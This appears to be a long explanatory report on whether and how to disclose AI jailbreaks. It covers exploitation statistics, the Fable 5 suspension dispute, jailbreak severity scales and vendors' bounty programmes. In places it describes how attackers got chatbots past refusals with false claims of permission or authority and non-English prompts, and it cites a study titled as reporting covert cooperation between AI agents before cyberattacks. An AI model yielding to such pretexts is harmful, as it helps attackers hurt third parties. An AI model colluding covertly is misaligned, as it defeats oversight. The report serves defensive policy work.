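Research on software supports both sides of the argument about publishing flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora and colleagues, 2010) measured how vendors react to publicity, using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public. That is good evidence that publication speeds up repairs, at least among the vendors of that period.

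Attackers react as well. An earlier study by Arora and two co-authors, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), counted attacks on decoy computers. When a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks jumped, presumably because the patch showed attackers where to look, and then declined. A company that changes safeguards on its own servers reveals less, since outsiders cannot inspect the new version and can only test how it behaves.

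Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared full and limited disclosure of security flaws in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). Attacks based on fully disclosed flaws spread faster and reached more of their potential targets, although the total volume of attacks did not rise. The effect was larger when many flaws became public at once and security staff were presumably stretched.

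The number of flaws added in 2026 to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). But the share that attackers use has stayed low, at about 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026 and 1.9 per cent a year earlier. The security firm VulnCheck counted 495 flaws with a first sign of exploitation in the first half of 2026 in its *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI tools, attackers had used 14.

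The number of flaws exploited soon after publication has also stayed steady, even though many more flaws have been published. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Attackers may have more flaws available than they have the time or motive to use.

The flaws that attackers do exploit seem to come under attack sooner than before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports VulnCheck's finding that the median time from publication to known exploitation is 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For about 23 per cent of the exploited flaws, the evidence of exploitation dated from publication day or earlier, and publication cannot have prompted the attacks that preceded it. Another security firm, Rapid7, found that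 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). That is hard to reconcile with a median of 80 days unless the two firms are counting different sets of flaws.

An average is also a poor guide to the worst cases. In November 2026 VulnCheck published two batches of flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for managing patients' health records, and set up decoy copies of the program in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of their entry in the catalogue. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. The speed suggests that publication prompted the attacks, though some attackers may already have known about the flaws.

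The 1.4 per cent figure is weak evidence that publishing a jailbreak is safe, because it counts only exploitation that somebody noticed and most of the catalogued flaws are in products that few criminals care about. A universal jailbreak of a leading chatbot affects a product with a very large number of users and can unlock many kinds of forbidden request, so attackers have far more reason to try it.

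### Whether defenders can use what they learn

Publication helps defenders only if they can turn the information into a lasting repair. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested how well AI agents attack and repair ordinary software. The study therefore concerns attacks made with AI, not attacks on AI systems. It used five programs with flaws that had no public advisory or fix, so the agents could not look up the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, repair scored higher than attack in two programs and lower in three. The gap was largest in one of those three, where attacks averaged 0.60 and repairs 0.08.

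The researchers also ran three systems on 209 flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 of them and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more flaws (175) than it exploited (161), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Part of the experiment resembles partial disclosure, because some agents received a hint about where in the code the flaw was. Across the systems tested, hints raised average repair scores in three of the five programs, by between 0.11 and 0.19, and made no difference in the other two. A smaller test with GPT-6 Sol compared the hint's effect on repairs and attacks. Of nine repairs, one improved and the rest were unchanged. Of seven attacks, one improved, two got worse and four were unchanged. This is weak evidence that knowing a flaw's location may help defenders more than attackers, as a single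 different result would change the comparison.

Many repairs did not stop other attacks. Another attack succeeded in 92 (about 18 per cent) of the 524 testing periods in which a defender had stopped the original one. In a separate contest, attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which a defender had changed the code. This result overstates the attackers' strength, because they could read the defender's changes and also won whenever a repair broke the program. Even so, a company that blocks only the example in a report and then announces a fix may be freeing the finder to publish too early. The risk is probably greater for AI flaws, because rewording a blocked attack can make it work again.

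Heldt and colleagues warn that their public and nonpublic tasks differ in difficulty and scoring, so comparing them does not show the effect of disclosure. The study therefore cannot show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders in general. Happe and colleagues expect that it will in the short term, because attacking takes fewer resources than defending, even if the same tools later give more organisations access to good defences.

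### Jailbreaks in circulation

Jailbreak prompts have spread publicly since ChatGPT's first months. Xinyue Shen and colleagues, in *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), collected 1,405 of them from Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. The five most effective succeeded about 95 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI could have read the same pages, so publicity alone had apparently not produced a lasting fix. Those models are long out of date, and companies now put much more effort into safeguards.

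Some attackers pay for jailbreaks even though many are free. The security firm Group-IB counted 251 posts on dark-web forums offering or seeking jailbreaks in the first nine months of 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. Google has described underground services that claim to run their own models but actually rely on jailbroken commercial ones. The fact that people buy jailbreaks weakens the claim that attackers would find everything themselves. Free publication would help these buyers most, because they can use the knowledge but are unable or unwilling to discover it.

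### What criminals and armed groups have used

The most serious reports of misuse concern Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, and trace back to a study that Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published on 10 July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, who said that both main factions had used commercial chatbots to help with explosives, weapons and attack plans, and that trained members could get around refusals.

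The former members said they had learned this from other jihadists. Foreign operatives visited camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and one session had 30 to 50 people. The factions then set up specialist units to answer members' questions. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that Islamic State operatives also taught online and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. One commander described getting past refusals with simple pretexts, and members switched to another chatbot when one would not answer.

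None of these accounts includes a technique from published research. The trainers may have picked up ideas from public forums or papers, but there is no evidence either way, and the pretexts described did not require such a source. The study is also limited as evidence of harm because it relies on former members' memories, mostly of events in 2024. It did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or test whether the same methods defeat current safeguards. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one company do not make society safer if others neglect them, and the members' habit of switching chatbots supports that.

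Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention Russian cybercriminals. Two documented cases fit this description, both involving Russian speakers who worked largely alone. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a fraudster who ran a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers for American conservatives and used a jailbroken Google Gemini as an assistant. The fraudster broke into 29 website administrators' accounts and at least one company, and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets. Trend Micro attributes the jailbreak to false claims of authority and prompts in languages other than English, and does not link it to any published technique.

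The other case does involve publication, but by a criminal for other criminals. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes someone who posted a jailbreaking tutorial on a Russian-language crime forum in March 2026. By June, the same person was promoting an automated hacking tool there, built partly on what the seller called a leaked copy of a developer's hidden instructions to its model. The account relies on the seller's own posts and identifies no victims, but it does show that a disclosure policy for researchers would not cover some important channels.

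Broader evidence comes from AI logs that hackers accidentally left exposed online. Cisco's Talos group studied these logs, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that claiming to have permission was often enough to overcome a refusal. In one case, a French-speaking hacker of modest skill did exploit a public disclosure, though of an ordinary software flaw. The hacker used an AI tool to turn the published details into an automated attack, scanned 9,180 computers and stole passwords and code from 54 systems. AI moved this hacker into the Goldilocks zone, but other novices in the logs got no further than building their tools.

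All these cases came to light through defectors, boastful sellers or careless hackers, so they may not include the more skilled attackers, who would be more likely to read technical papers. In these cases, people mostly succeeded with pretexts that anyone might think of. Publishing a sophisticated jailbreak would have done little to help attackers who could already get what they wanted by lying. As safeguards improve and simple pretexts stop working, more attackers will depend on techniques they could not have invented, and publishing one will do more damage than it would have done in 2024.

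## Judging how dangerous a finding is

Jailbreaks of the same chatbot can differ enormously in the harm they make possible, so anyone who learns of one has to judge how serious it is before deciding what to do. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic reached opposite judgements about the same report, and Claude Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks as a result. The AI industry had no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity at the time. Anthropic outlined a measure when the model came back online, and other groups have proposed their own.

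### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

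Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reports. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. Axios describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials that night to share its report and at least five other companies called between then and Friday morning. Both accounts could be true if Amazon spoke to officials more than once. Amazon declined to give details, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

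The accounts of Friday also differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was told it had 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified "national security threat". The export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

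The company then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

### What the two sides made of the report

Officials believed that Mythos had capabilities no other model had reached. On that view, any gap in Fable 5's safeguards might give attackers something they could not get elsewhere, and a prudent company would close the gap before arguing about it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there was a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access. Besides the concern over Amazon's report, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Fable 5* (Nolan, 2026) lists reported fears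 of unauthorized Chinese access.

Anthropic thought the report showed very little. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also objected that every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so if every company had to recall a model over one, new releases would halt across the industry.

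Later tests supported much of this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models also found the vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and the company's own Claude Opus 4.8. Every model the company tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit code. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere.

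Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes her argument that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. Moussouris told a journalist, whom Willison also quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her.

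Anthropic's evidence is strong for the vulnerabilities in the report, because anyone with the report and access to the weaker models could repeat the tests. It is less convincing about what else the technique might have done. Researchers' examples show only the least that a jailbreak can achieve, so an official worried about harder targets would learn little from seeing weaker models reproduce the easy ones. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it described no tests on harder targets and gave no success rates for the weaker models.

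Anthropic's 12 June statement about the report did not mention the exploit code. The company disclosed the code on 30 June but still described the behaviour as routine defensive work. Defenders do use such code to check that a patch works. But Anthropic's list of uses that Fable 5 should block includes developing exploits, so officials had some reason to treat this part of the report as a real failure of the safeguards.

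The government's case is harder to assess because the government published no evidence, and Anthropic says the directive did not explain the concern. Officials could fairly complain that Anthropic knew about Amazon's finding and had not blocked the technique. But they can hardly blame the company for not fixing anything else if they would not tell it what the problem was.

### What the fix achieved

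Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a different one.

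The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many, so outsiders can't tell how much the fix disrupts users' work. By Anthropic's own account, the benefit was small because attackers could get the same results from weaker models. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The fix makes more sense if officials were right to fear that the technique could lead to something worse.

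### Whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak

Anthropic said on 12 June that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards and none had found a universal jailbreak. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, writes that UK AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours. It worked in single exchanges, and within days the institute had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

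The two statements are compatible. Anthropic's was about how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, while AISI's progress from single exchanges to agent tasks was about how long and complex the work could be. A jailbreak can keep working throughout a long task and still unlock only a few kinds of request. CNAS calls AISI's earlier jailbreak of GPT-5.5 universal, but does not use the word for the one that worked on Fable 5.

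What counts as a universal jailbreak is still debatable. Anthropic's bounty rounds required success on all eight forbidden questions, but the June statement described a universal jailbreak as one that "can very broadly bypass the model's safeguards" and unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A jailbreak that unlocked a third of the forbidden tasks might or might not meet the June definition.

Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by whether they unlock anything dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the harmful ones. A minor jailbreak mostly gets answers to requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. On 30 June Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor, but it did not say whether this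 included AISI's.

Counting jailbreaks can mislead. When a company widens its safety margin, its model refuses more harmless requests, which testers can then find ways to get answered. The company may therefore receive more jailbreak reports even as its model becomes harder to misuse.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was developing the scale with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, whose report had started the dispute. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Graders assign a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

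Capability gain, also known as uplift, is how much one successful use of the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with available tools, including other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower because an attacker who has to pick a few good answers out of many bad ones still needs expertise of their own.

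Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill here is with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking. A jailbreak would score low on ease and high on gain if only an expert prompter could use it but it produced exploits that few hackers could write.

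Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique gets the highest score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be public. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines the provisional level:

provisional level = band for (gain + breadth + ease + discoverability)

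The one exception is that if capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Graders can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed findings.

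Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which would explain why the scores are added even though the factors appear to multiply (a powerful technique does no harm if nobody can obtain it). If each extra point on an axis multiplies the danger by some factor, adding points multiplies the danger. The rule about zero gain fits this reading, since a product is zero if one of its factors is zero. A score of 0 for discoverability does not end the scoring, which is sensible because a secret technique can leak.

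Adding the scores from each axis means a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A trick that helps attackers only slightly, but is public, easy and broadly useful, may score as high as a secret technique that produces a devastating exploit for a single program. Graders would have to use their discretion to raise the secret technique's level.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. It rates a basic database attack of the kind found in common tutorials as CJS-0.

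### How a score changes over time

Anthropic illustrates the zero-gain rule with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model in that month and gets it to find the vulnerability. No other tool can find it at that point, so the gain to an attacker is large. In another example, someone gets a present-day model to do the same thing, but every scanner can now detect Log4Shell, so the gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

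Publishing a jailbreak can raise its score even if nothing else changes. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak in confidence and it scores 0 for discoverability, so its total is the sum of its scores for capability gain, breadth and ease. If someone then posts the technique online, discoverability rises to its maximum, which may be enough to move the jailbreak up a level. If its capability gain is 0, however, the jailbreak is CJS-0 both before and after publication.

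Publishing a software vulnerability that a jailbreak revealed makes the jailbreak less useful to attackers, because once scanners and other models can detect the vulnerability, finding it with a jailbroken model no longer gives them an advantage.

The discoverability axis could give researchers a bad incentive, because Anthropic plans to use the scale to calibrate its response. A researcher who keeps a jailbreak confidential lowers its score and may wait longer for a fix than one who posts it. A company could avoid this by also scoring the jailbreak as if it had leaked, and using that higher score to set its deadline for a fix.

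When severity is measured by what attackers gain over existing tools, it can fall even as attackers become better off. If one developer releases a model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model count as less severe. That is reasonable for deciding which flaw to fix first, since fixing one model achieves little while attackers can use another. But if every developer excuses its own flaws by pointing to the others' models, none has much reason to improve its safeguards.

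Anthropic said the technique in Amazon's report provided no capability gain, which would make it CJS-0. An official who thought it could unlock Mythos-level skills would have scored it high on capability gain. The scale would have narrowed this disagreement, without resolving it, to the testable question of whether the technique produced anything that other public models could not.

### Other ways of scoring

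CNAS published its own four axes for judging a jailbreak on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality ranges from a single prompt, to many prompts in one domain, to many prompts across several domains. Depth ranges from a single exchange, to a longer conversation, to a long task in which the model acts as an agent. The "unlocks" axis covers how dangerous the resulting material is and whether attackers could already get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how widely the jailbreak can spread.

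Depth, or whether a jailbreak keeps working over many steps, is the most useful addition because an attacker who wants a model to carry out an intrusion needs it. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, so a grader would have to remember to include it under capability gain. CNAS's universality axis also covers jailbreaks that work across subjects, such as hacking and biological weapons. However, CNAS does not say how to combine its four axes, so two graders could agree on all of them and still disagree about the overall severity.

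0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, has a precise formula. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*D*)

Here *V* and *M* are the shares of tested vendors and tested models that the jailbreak affects, *S* is how flexibly it works across subjects, and *D* is how dangerous the output is. Each runs from 0 to 1.

Under these weights, a widespread jailbreak can outscore one that is more flexible and dangerous. Suppose 0DIN tests ten models from five vendors. A jailbreak that affects only one model, but works on every subject and produces the most dangerous output possible, scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65. A jailbreak that affects all ten models, but has middling flexibility and danger (0.5 each), scores 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 7.

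That ranking suits a programme that reports flaws to many vendors, but it would suit a case like Fable 5 less well, because officials were worried about one model's exceptional abilities. 0DIN's formula also has no separate term for what attackers can already do with other tools. If a technique gets similar results from every company's model, its 0DIN score rises, even though a grader using Anthropic's scale might conclude that the capability is widely available and lower the score for gain.

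| What a grader considers | Anthropic | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of requests unlocked | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, across domains | Flexibility across subjects |
| Danger of what the attacker gets | Capability gain over existing tools | Unlocks | Danger of the output |
| How easily others can use the technique | Discoverability and ease of weaponization | Diffusion | No separate term |
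| Long tasks carried out by agents | No separate axis | Depth | No separate term |
| Number of companies affected | No separate axis | No separate axis | Shares of vendors and models |

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* separates a flaw's qualities into "Base" measures for those that are constant over time and across users, "Threat" measures for those that change over time, and "Environmental" measures for those particular to one user's systems. Anthropic's draft combines permanent and changing qualities in a single total, so a CJS level could be out of date within months and should always include a date.

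Experience with CVSS also suggests that a severity score is a poor basis for deciding what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision method that considers factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Security teams can also consult a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw within 30 days. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need good records of misuse, but most known cases were discovered by luck.

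Resilient Cyber's other main criticism is that the score leaves out where a company has deployed the model. The same jailbreak might make a customer service chatbot say something embarrassing, but could cause serious damage on an agent with access to a firm's production systems. CVSS lets each organisation adjust a score for its own circumstances, but most never do. Firms that build on other companies' models would probably skip this step too, especially if the developer has told them only the level, not the class of attack.

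### Who should do the grading

Anthropic's scale requires judgement on every axis, and the company whose model has failed may be the one judging. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale maintained by the companies it applies to will lack credibility, as would a software vendor's own system for scoring its flaws. Gleave says developers already dispute the severity of outsiders' findings. The zero-gain rule makes this problem worse, because a developer that decides other models can do the same thing never has to consider the remaining axes. The floor does not help, since it only stops graders from lowering the level after adding up the scores.

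Developers are well placed to grade findings first because they can immediately test variations of a jailbreak on their own systems. Anthropic also keeps 30 days of Fable 5 customers' data, which helps it investigate jailbreaks. It has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Waiting for an outside panel could give attackers extra days. A reasonable compromise would be to let the developer act on its own provisional grade and have someone else review it afterwards.

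Finders would be biased toward overstating severity if they did the grading, because a more severe flaw brings them a larger reward and more attention. Amazon's position was especially complicated because it is Anthropic's investor, business partner and rival.

CNAS proposes a government process in which CAISI and the NSA would reproduce a reported jailbreak, along with variants, and test it on models from across the industry. They would then judge its severity, share the findings within government and decide when to make it public. Depending on the severity, the response could be a patch for that one jailbreak, broader changes to the safeguards, access only for users with verified identities, or an end to public access. The government could also strengthen the systems that attackers would likely target.

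This would have been better than what happened in June, when a phone call led to a shutdown within about a day. But a government can also be a biased judge. Axios describes a long-running dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic over what its models can do and how people may use them. One person familiar with the matter called the controls a "de-facto licensing regime" that would deter companies from defying the White House.

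Secret criteria would make it hard to tell a fair judgement from an unfair one. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models and decided not to publish it. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would give developers some protection from arbitrary decisions and let outsiders check whether a company deserved the decision it got.

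Resilient Cyber favours having a standards body maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, as the most natural choice. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, then at version 0.8, covers data poisoning and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. A neutral body could stop developers from writing the rules in their own favour, but developers could still apply those rules leniently if the body did no grading itself.

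In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, in the style of CVSS. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the scale scores a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A scale that several rivals share should be harder for any one of them to skew, because competitors have reason to notice when one of them grades itself too leniently. But the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a board made up of staff from its six member companies, all of which would benefit from low grades if high ones led to government action.

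Outside testing would help whoever maintains the scale. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions to estimate the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI works with developers, so it is not fully independent of them, but it is not testing its own product. A tester such as FAR.AI or CAISI could use the same approach to settle many disputes over capability gain. It could give the task from a jailbreak report to several public models and publish how often each succeeded, without revealing the jailbreak.

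## Reporting a flaw to the companies that can fix it

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw has to reach the right company, which has to reproduce the flaw and fix it. Any other affected companies have to do the same before the embargo ends. Software companies have done this for decades, but AI flaws complicate every step. Suppose a researcher working alone discovers a jailbreak that gets three companies' chatbots to give detailed help with a biological weapon.

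### Finding a company that will take the report

The researcher first needs somewhere to send the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting policies at 264 AI companies drawn from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched the companies' websites, the main bug bounty platforms and search engines, and found that 96 companies (36 per cent) had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Another 40 per cent ran bounties, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and 8 per cent gave only a contact address.

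Only 48 companies (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often these policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Mentions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

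Each of these percentages covers only the policies that mention that flaw, so they are easy to misread. Three companies said they accepted jailbreak reports, which is 27 per cent of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks but about 1 per cent of all 264 companies. If one of the 11 changed its policy, the 27 per cent figure would move by nine points.

Companies seem readiest to accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. Model extraction takes a developer's intellectual property, while a jailbreak mostly endangers third parties. Companies accepted flaws in 29 of the 32 policy mentions that described them by their effect on security, such as access to another customer's data. The reason companies gave most often for excluding AI flaws was that the flaw had no demonstrable impact on security or that the model was behaving as expected.

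Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles. They called 46 companies proactive for explaining how to report at least some AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Eight others, including OpenAI at the time, sent them to a separate channel that paid nothing. Another 115 companies were silent about AI, which does not always mean they refuse reports. For example, the maker of the coding assistant Cursor had fixed a prompt injection even though its policy never mentioned AI flaws. The label for the remaining 103 companies, "restrictive", is misleading because 96 of them had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind and only seven explicitly refused AI reports.

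The study's record of policy changes stops in August 2025. Some large developers have since opened new channels, but finders may not know about them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and interviewed people who look for AI flaws, many of whom had not heard of OpenAI's or Anthropic's channels. Only three of the 12 systems let a finder stay anonymous. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre of MIT complained that people either email flaws to a developer and hear nothing more, or post them on social media to shame the company, neither of which ensures a fix.

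### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023 but excluded jailbreaks. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Google pays whoever reports a flaw first, and it struggles to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. There may also be an infinite number of jailbreaks for any model, so blocking them all may be impossible.

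The first reason does not cover people outside the session, such as the victims of a weapon or a fraud. The other two are real difficulties, but Anthropic and OpenAI avoid them for jailbreaks related to biological weapons. Both companies give participants a fixed set of forbidden questions and pay the full reward only for a universal jailbreak, so their staff have a clear test of success and presumably fewer reports to compare.

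Google later added another argument in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), which said that people should report harmful content through the feedback buttons in its products because the buttons record the model version and context that its safety teams need. That is a sensible reason to collect reports inside the product. But when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could only label an answer as unsafe. They found nowhere to describe the technique, and they received no acknowledgement. Google could meet most of their objections by adding a text box and a reference number.

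Google does pay for some attacks on its AI. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes prompt injection as a category, but its top reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data. A prompt injection that did this would apparently qualify. The researcher with the biological jailbreak would get nothing from Google, because the harm is in the model's answer.

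### What the finder has to agree to

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for biological jailbreaks that require an application and an NDA. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that gets a model to answer five biological safety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both companies' bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the test questions in both are now biological. A chemical weapons jailbreak like the one Barton-Cooper sent to xAI might therefore earn nothing unless it also worked on those questions.

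Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not reveal any jailbreak, the test questions, details of the safeguards, which models they tested or who else took part. Anthropic may use and publish participants' submissions indefinitely. It also decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak deserves a reward.

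Anthropic's terms are very different for jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can use it without signing an NDA, and that finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Finders may also report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic pays nothing for reports, and the channel covers only Fable 5.

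| Programme | What it accepts | Top reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | NDA covers all findings |
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber channel | Hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | After agreeing the timing |
| Google's AI bounty | Attacks on accounts, data and models, but not jailbreaks | $20,000 | After reasonable notice |

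Google rejects the researcher's jailbreak, but its terms for the flaws it accepts are generous. Brown and Jaycox sum them up as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google requires time to fix a flaw before it pays, but it does not try to control what finders publish afterwards.

### The argument over confidentiality

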